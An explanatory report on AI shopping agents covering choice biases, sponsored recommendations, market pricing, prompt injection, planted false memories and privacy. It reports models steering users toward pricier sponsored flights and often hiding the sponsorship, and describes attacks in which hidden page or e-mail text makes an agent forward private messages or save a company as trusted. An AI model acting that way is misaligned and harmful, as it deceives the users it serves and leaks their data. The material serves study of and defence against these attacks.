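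Visa didn't publish a separate score for needless questions, so readers can't tell from its headline figures whether the best models asked efficiently or simply asked a lot, or why models missed a need. *EComAgentBench* (2026) describes a shopping test designed to trace each missed requirement to the request, the user's profile or an answer the agent should have asked for. The models in Visa's test had to rely on the conversation, so a good preference profile might have improved their results. On the other hand, a simulated shopper has a fixed list of needs, while many real shoppers don't know exactly what they need.

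The published figures vary slightly. *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same test published a week later, gives an overall pass rate of 56.6% and a rate of 33% for passing all three attempts. It does not explain the difference, which is too small to matter. The best and worst scores were the same.

Visa has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells payment services for shopping agents. In December 2025, it predicted that millions of people would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. In September 2026, Visa (2026) published a survey in which only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments, but 61% said they would trust Visa to handle purchases made by agents. A test that shows agents to be promising but unreliable suits Visa, which sells services meant to make agents' purchases trustworthy. Visa describes the benchmark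 as complementary research and has opened it to the public, so others can check at least some of the results. The test also stopped before checkout and payment, where Visa earns its money, though the company plans to add those steps.

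## Do agents choose well, and how do sellers respond?

Once an agent knows what a user wants, it must still pick one product. It makes sense to apply hard limits first, such as "never buy refurbished" or a budget of $600, because they rule a product out however good it is otherwise. The agent can then compare the remaining products by trading one advantage against another, such as a better picture against a lower price.

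### Limits and trade-offs

Suppose three televisions have scores out of 10 for price, quality and delivery, with cheaper sets scoring higher on price. The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Delivery has a weight of 0.2 throughout, and the last two columns show the totals for two ways of dividing the remaining weight between price and quality.

| Television | Price | Quality | Delivery | Total (price 0.5, quality 0.3) | Total (price 0.4, quality 0.4) |
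|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| C (refurbished) | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8.9 | 8.6 |

C has the highest total both times, so an agent that treated "never refurbished" as another factor to weigh could easily buy it. Without C, moving a tenth of the weight from price to quality changes the winner from A to B. B would also have won with the first set of weights if the agent had given A 7 for price instead of 8. Few people could say whether price has a weight of 0.5 or 0.4 for them, so an agent can know a user's preferences fairly well and still pick the wrong product.

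Language models don't necessarily weigh things up like this. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents two similar products in a test shop and told them to put the better one in the basket. Some agents also got a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." Those agents chose mainly by the preference it mentioned, which largely suppressed the effect of everything else. A person on a tight budget probably doesn't want a much worse television to save $5.

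Without such a sentence, the agents mostly chose by customer rating, and by price when the ratings were equal. Llama 4 Maverick was 30 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it was cheaper when ratings could differ, and 93 points more likely when they were the same. Even small differences in price or rating affected the agents' choices, and larger ones had little extra effect.

### Position, badges and ratings

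The most detailed measurements come from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a mock online shop and randomly changed products' positions and badges, so any resulting change in sales was due to the position or badge. The pages contained no hidden instructions. The table shows how three changes would affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

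| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position also had a large effect. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the second row to the first could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only about 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't reduce the effect much. Position also mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, although Gemini 2.5 Flash then favoured the third product and the other two models favoured the first.

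A sponsored label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen. Advertising could still help sellers, because they usually pay for a better position as well as the label, and the benefit of that position could easily outweigh the label's effect.

Cherep and colleagues had 17 models and 30 people choose between the same pairs of products, with each person making 50 choices. They added short messages to some products, such as "This product is a best seller!" The table shows how much each advantage changed a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

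| | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Has a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, almost always chose the first product it saw. The most effective message was that Wirecutter, a product review site, had named the product its top pick.

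Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more biased than people, but their comparison probably exaggerates the difference. People disagree, so if some prefer cheap products and others distrust them, their preferences cancel out and the average effect of price is small even when everyone cares about it. Repeated choices by one model don't cancel out in this way.

A strong response to a cue isn't always a mistake. Choosing the better-rated of two similar products is reasonable, though Cherep and colleagues point out that ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality. An expert's recommendation is also useful if it is true. Position is different because the experimenters chose it at random, so it carried no information about the product.

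### Putting a price on a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more an agent would pay for a product with a sales message. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a one-sentence sales message to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

When GPT-4o was choosing, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. It offset 13.4% for Llama-3.3-70B but only 1.8% for Claude Sonnet. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but a price increase of 1.6% was enough to cancel that advantage. Claude Sonnet avoided the product with this message, choosing it 19% of the time at equal prices.

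Another test compared "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for the product with the first sentence, which is clearly an error because both sentences give the same information. Llama-3.3-70B showed no preference between the two.

These percentages also depend on how strongly price affects a model's choices. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing some products with a message even when they cost more than twice as much as the alternative. But when neither of two identical products had a message and their prices differed by 10%, it still chose the more expensive one 44% of the time, so it was largely ignoring price. Buecheler and colleagues tested only 12 pairs of products, six of headphones and six of coffee machines, and they warn that the exact percentages vary with the product and the wording of the request.

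The evidence on position bias is less consistent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study of a simulated market, found that GPT-4.1 chose each of three identical businesses almost equally often, despite their different places on a list. For the same model, Allouah and colleagues found that a place in the first row offset a doubling of price. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that position bias was low for most language models in its experiment and higher for people. Position bias therefore seems to depend heavily on how a shop presents its products, and a result from one layout may not apply to another.

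Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave quite differently. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) adds that in most such studies, researchers write the requests themselves and send them directly to the models, not through the products consumers use.

### How sellers can win over agents

Sellers can take advantage of these tendencies without saying anything false. Allouah and colleagues had a second language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. On average, this raised the product's market share by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. About three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect. But a few produced large gains, including one of 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

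A seller could improve on these results by testing several descriptions and keeping the best. Buecheler and colleagues did something similar with nine sales messages for headphones. They chose the best message and tested it again, and it offset a price increase 13.3 percentage points larger than the average message did. If every seller did the same, many of the gains would presumably cancel out, and the descriptions would be written for agents more than for people.

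A seller can also lose sales when a developer updates the model behind a shopping agent. Allouah and colleagues found that agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others entirely, and that updates sometimes drastically changed which products they bought most. A shop that depended on one popular agent would therefore have reason to keep testing its pages, even if its products and customers stayed the same.

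### Commissions and advertising

The company that provides an agent may earn more from some purchases than others. In the television example, a commission could act like a bonus of 0.5 points for B, which would then beat A by 7.1 to 7.0. The user would have trouble detecting this, because an honest agent that gave quality slightly more weight would also have chosen B.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such conflicts of interest. A user asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The model's instructions suggested, but didn't require, prioritising the sponsoring airlines. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended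 the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed disadvantaged.

This result is compatible with the finding that agents avoid products labelled "Sponsored", because a model can discount advertising on a shop's page and still follow a request from the company running the agent. Wu and colleagues put their suggestion in that company's instructions.

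Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI has started to include advertisements in ChatGPT. However, their experiment tested only models that were told to favour a sponsor, which is different from showing an advertisement next to an answer. Some models often failed to mention that a recommendation was sponsored. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose this 98% of the time, although it was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight.

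Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a request of about thirty tokens cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in open-source models, and to zero in the OpenAI models tested, which included GPT-4o. But users have to know to add the request, and many would have no reason to suspect a problem, since GPT-4o disclosed the sponsorship only 29% of the time when it brought up a sponsored alternative.

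It is harder to show how much sponsorship harms people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers browsed a real catalogue and chose a book to keep. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which summarises the results, readers chose sponsored books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when a search page listed them near the top. But when the researchers compared keeping the book with getting $1, they found no significant sign that readers valued the sponsored books less. This measure is rough, and choosing a bad book does less harm than choosing a bad television.

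*Selective Elicitation* uses simulated shoppers to study whether an agent might favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. If the sponsor's television supports Dolby Vision but has a glossy screen, the agent could ask whether the user cares about Dolby Vision and never ask about reflections. Every answer it gave could still be accurate. A report from the Open Markets Institute, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, argues that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a company.

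### What price comparison does to prices

Agents may also change the prices sellers charge. In *Shopbot Economics*, Kephart and Greenwald (1999) modelled markets in which some buyers used shopping bots, and argued that easier searching could dramatically alter how markets behave.

Both sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply and is worth 10 to every buyer. A share *s* of buyers have agents that take the lowest price. The other buyers don't compare prices. They split evenly between the two sellers and will pay any price up to 10.

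A seller who charges 10 can always sell to half of the buyers who don't compare. For each buyer in the market, this brings in

10 × (1 − *s*)/2.

A seller who charges a lower price *p*, and is the cheaper of the two, also gets every buyer with an agent. This brings in

*p* × [(1 − *s*)/2 + *s*] = *p* × (1 + *s*)/2.

Setting the two amounts equal gives the lowest price worth charging:

*p* = 10(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*).

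When 20% of buyers have agents, this is 6.67. When 80% do, it is 1.11.

Neither seller can settle on one price, because the other would undercut it slightly. Once prices reached the minimum, a seller would earn more by going back to 10. In equilibrium, each seller therefore picks a price at random between the minimum and 10, like a shop that holds occasional sales. Hal Varian's "A Model of Sales" (1980), which Kephart and Greenwald cite, analysed this kind of pricing.

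Each seller earns as much on average as it would by always charging 10, so buyers pay an average of 10(1 − *s*). This falls from 8 to 2 as *s*, the share of buyers with agents, rises from 20% to 80%. The average price for buyers without agents also falls, from 8.11 to 2.75, because a seller can't charge them more than it charges agents.

In this example, all prices are the same if nobody has an agent or if everybody does, and they differ when only some people do. So wider use of agents can either widen or narrow the spread of prices. *The impact of shopbot use on prices and price dispersion* notes that models of the first shopping bots predicted lower prices but disagreed about whether the differences between shops would grow or shrink. *Examining Electronic Markets in Which Intelligent Agents Are Used for Comparison Shopping* found that giving bots a memory of past prices could also change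 what buyers paid.

Modern agents often make a shortlist before they or their users choose. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) points out that if the agent considers prices at both stages, a seller's price affects both whether the product is shortlisted and whether anyone then buys it. That could give sellers another reason to cut prices.

In *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart expected sellers to respond to shopping bots with programs that set prices automatically. Books.com, an early online bookshop, already had a program that slightly undercut the lowest of three quoted prices. Undercutting helps buyers, but pricing programs may also learn to avoid price wars. If two sellers' programs immediately match each other's price cuts, neither seller gains by cutting first. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which independent pricing agents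 kept prices above the competitive level, and cites real-world evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017.

### Why shared biases matter

The fall in prices depends on agents choosing the lowest price. Suppose 80% of buyers have agents, but half of those agents choose products by position or badge and ignore price. If these agents' choices are split evenly between the two sellers, they have the same effect as buyers who don't compare prices, so only 40% of buyers are comparing. The lowest price worth charging then rises from 1.11 to 4.29.

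If the agents all share the same bias, the result is worse. The favoured seller can count on the 40% of buyers whose agents favour it and half of the 20% without agents, which adds up to half of all buyers. It can earn 5 per buyer in the market by charging 10, so it has no reason to charge less than 5.56, even if that would win over all the agents that compare prices. The other seller can win those agents by charging slightly less than 5.56, so it has no reason to cut its price further.

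| How the agents choose | Lowest price worth charging | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| All take the lowest price | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| Half have a favourite, evenly split between the sellers | 4.29 | 6.00 |
| Half favour the same seller | 5.56 | 7.78 |

The shared bias therefore eliminates about 72% of the price drop from 10 to 2. The favoured position would also be very valuable to sellers, so the shop that controls it could charge them for it.

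More generally, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that people can be worse off when many of them adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than each alternative. A mistake that has little effect on a market when one person makes it adds up when a million agents make it. The paper also simulated a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings responded to the agents' choices. The agents agreed strongly on the first day, but how long this lasted depended on the market's rules. The agreement might end, for example, if a favoured carrier ran out of trucks.

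Shared biases can also lower prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes theoretical work by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices lower market prices. Agents that overreact to the words "tight budget" might have this effect, since sellers would gain more from cutting prices. Their users could still end up with worse televisions than they wanted.

Estimates of the harm also depend on the assumed strength of the biases. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), another simulation, assumes that position can add 1.30 to a product's appeal, but that differences in quality and price add only about 0.15. This assumption may fit some models and layouts, but it would greatly exaggerate the bias of the better models in *Magentic Marketplace*.

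### Agents on both sides

In *Magentic Marketplace*, agents represented the businesses as well as the customers. Each customer's agent had to find a restaurant or contractor that met every requirement, ask about details such as parking, and accept an offer. In the larger version, 100 customers could choose among 300 businesses. A deal that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the customer, who still had to pay for it.

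When given the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

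The models also strongly favored the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. They usually chose the third offer less than 7% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that being first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If agents like these were common, a business could gain more by replying faster than by lowering its price. In the two-seller example, an agent that accepts the first offer isn't comparing prices. Much of this might be fixable outside the model, for instance with software that holds back all offers until a deadline.

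In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic tried a similar market with real people and possessions. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace chat service, without asking anyone to approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Afterwards, 46% said they would pay for such a service, though people who work for an AI company are probably unusually keen on the idea.

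Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is substantial given an average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

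People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. This is understandable, because a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike doesn't normally find out that another agent could have got $65. Participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance.

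Agents can also bargain badly for a business. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. A buyer's gain may therefore come from mistakes by the seller's agent, and would shrink as such agents improved.

In *Project Deal*, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had inferred his taste very accurately from an interview of less than ten minutes, but it had no strict rule against buying duplicates, and he had no chance to stop the purchase.

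## Can web pages manipulate an agent?

A seller may rewrite a product description so that an agent comparing products will choose theirs. A web page can also be written to change what the agent is doing, for example by getting it to send the user's address to a stranger. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which a language model wrongly treats text in a page or message as an instruction. Deceptive layouts can steer the agent's choices, and a page can plant a false entry in the agent's memory that skews later recommendations.

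### Why a model mistakes page text for an instruction

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, the preference profile and the text of the web page as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the user's words priority, but this is only a learned tendency that the right text can override. Databases had a similar problem because attackers could type commands into boxes meant for names and addresses. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, but current language models have no equally strict separation.

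An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page. For example, it should follow a checkout page's instruction to choose a delivery date before continuing. It has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and attackers will try to make harmful ones look as if they do.

If an agent can only read pages and answer questions, the worst result is usually a wrong answer. The same mistake is much more serious when the agent has access to accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 describes an e-mail whose hidden text gets an agent to forward the user's private messages when the user merely asks for a summary of their inbox. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same e-mail can work on every agent that reads it. Anthropic considers any agent vulnerable if it can both read private data and act for the user. Most shopping agents can do both,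 since they need a delivery address and a way to pay.

Web pages can manipulate an agent even if it avoids disreputable sites. Anthropic points out in a discussion of browser agents that any page, embedded document, advertisement or script could carry an attack. Even an honest shop's pages contain reviews by strangers and often advertisements from other companies.

### How often attacks succeed

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The table shows its September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1. In each scenario, an attacker had a fixed number of attempts to make the agent follow a planted instruction.

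| Test | Attempts per scenario | Extra defences off | Extra defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a browser (110 scenarios) | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen (14) | 200 | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Writing code, older attacker (40) | 200 | 9.26%, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Writing code, newer attacker (40) | 200 | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |

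The extra defences were "probes", which check incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also included a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

The browser test is the closest to shopping, and its result with defences on looks excellent. But for this test, Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, instead of designing new ones for Fable 5.1. In the other tests, the attacker was a program from the security firm Gray Swan that had practised on the same scenarios.

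The two coding results show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker. The model and the scenarios were the same, but an attack program with longer and more varied training raised the success rate from 9% to 57%. Anthropic treats the newer program as a stress test, because real attackers usually can't practise on the system they are targeting and risk detection if they try 200 times. This is less reassuring for consumer agents, because anyone can sign up for one and test a page on their own account before publishing it.

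Many of the successful attacks worked on another model, not on Fable 5.1. A safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks sometimes passes a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the newer coding test, all the successful attacks were on the older model, and none worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successes came after a switch to another model. The safeguard against misuse had therefore weakened the protection against manipulation, and a user who chose an agent for its robust model might not have had that model during an attack.

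Robustness has improved quickly, at least on some tests. VentureBeat reports results for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as it operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so this was probably much the same test in which Fable 5.1 failed only two scenarios. Opus 4.6 also resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment, so a good result on one kind of task is a poor guide to another.

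Gray Swan's benchmark roughly compares different companies' models. It has 37 scenarios and uses attacks from public competitions. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%. The Claude models had no defences specific to prompt injection in this test, while the other models may have had some.

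These scores also change when the test changes. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and the model's rate was 4.8%.

Newer models seem to continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, though it refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports a marked improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. Progress in cheap models matters because companies have an obvious reason to use them to read many pages.

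### Why a 1% success rate matters

In tests of an earlier version of Anthropic's browser extension, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. If each attack succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

When *q* is 1%, this is 9.6% for 10 attacks and 63% for 100.

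Most pages contain no attack. Suppose an agent opens 10,000 pages a year, about 27 a day, and one page in 1,000 is hostile. The agent will meet 10 attacks. If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding (*q*), the user has a 9.6% chance of suffering at least one successful attack during the year. Among a million users, that is about 96,000 victims. Cutting *q* to 0.1% reduces the number to about 10,000.

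The formula assumes that every attack is equally likely to work, but Anthropic's results suggest otherwise. If the 29 successes in the browser test had been spread at random across the 110 scenarios, they would have affected about 26 of them. They affected only 10, and in those 10, the attacks worked 29% of the time. A real attacker would keep only the attacks that worked, so the average rate for a mixed set of attacks can greatly understate the danger from the most effective ones, especially if a million agents run on the same model.

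If no attack succeeds in 110 scenarios, the agent's true failure rate in scenarios of that kind could still be as high as 2.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Untested kinds of attack could succeed more often.

### Deceptive design

A deceptive design, often called a dark pattern, steers visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A shop might pre-tick the box for an extended warranty, make the button for declining a subscription hard to find, or reveal a fee only on the last page. These designs don't include instructions to the agent, so a classifier that looks for planted instructions will probably miss them.

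Shops designed these tricks for people, and some of them rely on haste or embarrassment. An agent can read all the small print without getting tired, but it may still respond to pressure, as GPT-4o did to warnings of low stock.

How an agent reads the page also affects what it notices. The accessibility tree should list a ticked box as ticked, however small it is, while an agent that works from screenshots might overlook it. But the tree's labels can differ from the ones people see, so a site could mislead an agent without human visitors noticing. An agent trying to finish a purchase may also take the most prominent route through the checkout, and the shop decides which route that is.

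A budget gives only partial protection. If the user's limit is $600, adding a $60 warranty to a $580 television exceeds it and the agent should stop, but the same warranty fits within the budget if the television costs $500. The agent would do better to compare every item in the final basket with the request and remove anything the user didn't ask for.

### False memories

An ordinary prompt injection lasts only as long as its text stays in the prompt, so the attacker has to reach the agent again after the task ends. But an agent that learns preferences carries information from one task to the next. If a page can get a false entry into the preference profile, the agent may use that entry in every related task until somebody deletes it.

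Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies had already tried to advertise this way. Their websites had buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links from e-mail traffic. They came from 31 real businesses in fields including finance, health and law. One was a security firm, and some had used free tools that generate the buttons.

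Suppose a user clicks such a button on an electronics blog in May and asks for a television in November. The assistant finds a note saying the user trusts the blog, and recommends the blog's top-rated set. None of the pages it opens in November contains an attack, so scanning them would reveal nothing wrong. The user has probably forgotten the blog. The false note also looks just like a real preference, which the assistant is supposed to follow.

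If the agent buys the recommended brand, it may later mistake its own purchase for the user's preference, and deleting the note wouldn't correct that. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust its comments, which anyone can write.

Microsoft's figures show how many companies tried this but not how often it worked. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its assistant, Copilot. Microsoft also sells security software that can search for these links. Still, Microsoft found 31 companies trying this in one kind of traffic in two months, and adding a button to a website takes little technical skill.

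Distrusting web pages isn't enough to solve this problem, because the request reaches the agent as if the user had typed it. It would help if the agent asked before saving anything that favours a particular company, and recorded where each memory came from so that the user could delete everything from one source. Microsoft advises people to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but it admits that many wouldn't suspect a problem or know how to check.

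### Defences and what they cost

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. This adds little or no delay when the agent is working. It also seems to help. Anthropic reports that in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 on prompt injection. But the model learns only from attacks that somebody has thought of, and too much of this training could make it ignore legitimate instructions, such as those at a checkout. More capable models also aren't always more robust. In the browser test without extra defences, attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1, although switches to other models explain part of the gap.

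Classifiers add a second check. They cut the success rate of attacks in the newer coding test by more than three-quarters, but made no difference when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, where hardly any attacks succeeded even without them. Classifiers also take time and computing power, and raise false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches nine out of ten attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pages. In the example with 10,000 pages a year, it would catch 9 attacks and raise 50 false alarms. A user who saw all 59 warnings might soon stop reading them.

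Anthropic argues that an attack must get past two checks, one on incoming text and one on outgoing actions. If each independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get through both. But the check on actions may find little evidence of an attack when an agent is shopping, because buying the wrong television doesn't look suspicious the way forwarding an inbox to a stranger does. It looks almost the same as buying the right one.

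Microsoft also uses spotlighting, which PYMNTS describes as a way to isolate untrusted text. This helps the model distinguish the page from the user's request, but the model still has to process both.

A stricter design divides the work between two models. The first reads web pages but can't click, pay or send anything, while the second can take those actions but never sees the pages' text. The first can pass on information only in a fixed form, such as a price in dollars and a yes or no for "refurbished". A hostile page could still make the first model report a refurbished product as new, but the form leaves no room for an instruction to forward the user's e-mail.

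This design makes the agent less flexible. The model with the permissions can't respond to an unexpected message at the checkout unless the designers provided for it. If they add a free-text field, attackers can use it to reach that model. The design also suits some tasks badly, such as dealing with whatever is in a user's inbox, because the user wants the agent to act on text that other people wrote.

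Restricting the agent to certain sites is simpler. If it visits only 20 approved shops, it will probably meet far fewer attacks, but it will miss any better price elsewhere. Reviews and advertisements on the approved sites could still contain attacks. Developers can also restrict the agent's access to accounts, for example by giving a shopping agent a card with a low limit and blocking its access to e-mail. The agent could not then fetch a confirmation code that a shop sent by e-mail. Many products also ask the user to approve important actions.

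### Is better detection enough?

One view is that developers can reduce the problem to an acceptable level without eliminating it, as banks have done with card fraud. Attack success rates have fallen a long way in 2026, and The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's later browser test, attacks on the same model succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios with the extra defences off, but in none with them on.

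The opposing view is that no amount of training or filtering will make a model reliable enough, so designers should assume some attacks will succeed and limit what a manipulated agent can do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The comparison with card fraud has limits, because a bank can refund a payment but nobody can undo the leak of a private message.

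Which view is right depends largely on what the agent has access to. In the example with 10 attacks a year and a 1% success rate, an average of 0.1 attacks would succeed each year. If each success leads to an unwanted $30 purchase, the expected loss is $3 a year, which many people would accept for the time they save, but it rises to $2,000 if each success empties a $20,000 account. A tenfold improvement in detection would still leave an expected loss of $200, and a better attacker could reverse the improvement. A card with a $600 limit would cap the loss on that card at $600, even if every attack succeeded.

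## What does an agent know about its user, and what does it reveal?

A spending limit can cap how much money a manipulated agent loses, but it doesn't protect the information the agent holds. An agent can also reveal that information without any attack, for instance by telling a shop more than the shop needs to know.

### What an agent collects

An agent that learns preferences needs a lot of material about its user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. The table gives examples of what an agent may hold and what someone could infer from it.

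| What the agent holds | How it helps | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing history | Shows interests | Illness, religion, plans to change jobs |
| Purchases | Show brands, sizes and budgets | Income, pregnancy, diabetes |
| Messages and calendar | Show dates and plans | When the user is away, who their friends are |
| Address and payment details | Let the agent order things | Where the user lives, which bank they use |
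| Screenshots | Let the agent read pages | Anything on the screen, including other people's messages |

Combining these records can reveal more than any one of them. For example, someone with access to the user's calendar and delivery address could learn that the house at that address will be empty for two weeks while the user is in Spain.

Agents also store their own conclusions about users. Atlas, a browser that OpenAI retired in August 2026, could keep "browser memories". OpenAI's example was a memory that the user regularly shops for specialty tea on two named sites. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is a privacy minefield* reports that Lena Cohen, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, found that Atlas had saved much more sensitive memories, with details about reproductive health services and the name of a real doctor.

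*Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) describes an audit of AI assistants that people add to their browsers. The researchers tested each assistant on 20 websites, half of them private sites that required a login. According to BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You*, five assistants, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, used people's activity to profile them by age, gender, income and interests. Perplexity's assistant ranked as the most private, partly because it couldn't recall earlier conversations. These products change quickly, so the ranking may no longer hold.

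### On the device or on a server

If the profile stays on the user's device, a breach at the provider can't expose it. But the user may lose it with the device, and a model small enough to run on a laptop is usually less capable. A profile on the provider's servers works with larger models, is available on both phone and laptop, and lets the agent work while both are switched off. But the user must trust the provider's security and its promises about how it will use the data.

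Klepper and Kulikowski call an agent that works in the browser with local data a "zero-party agent", and note that it can block operations that would share those data. Many products are only partly local. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* explains that an assistant in the Firefox browser may infer an interest in veganism from a search for vegan restaurants. By default, a Mozilla server makes the inference, then Mozilla stores the result on the user's device and doesn't keep the data. According to Digital Watch's *Comet browser update puts privacy in users’ hands*, Perplexity's browser, Comet, keeps passwords and payment details on the device but shares some other data for processing.

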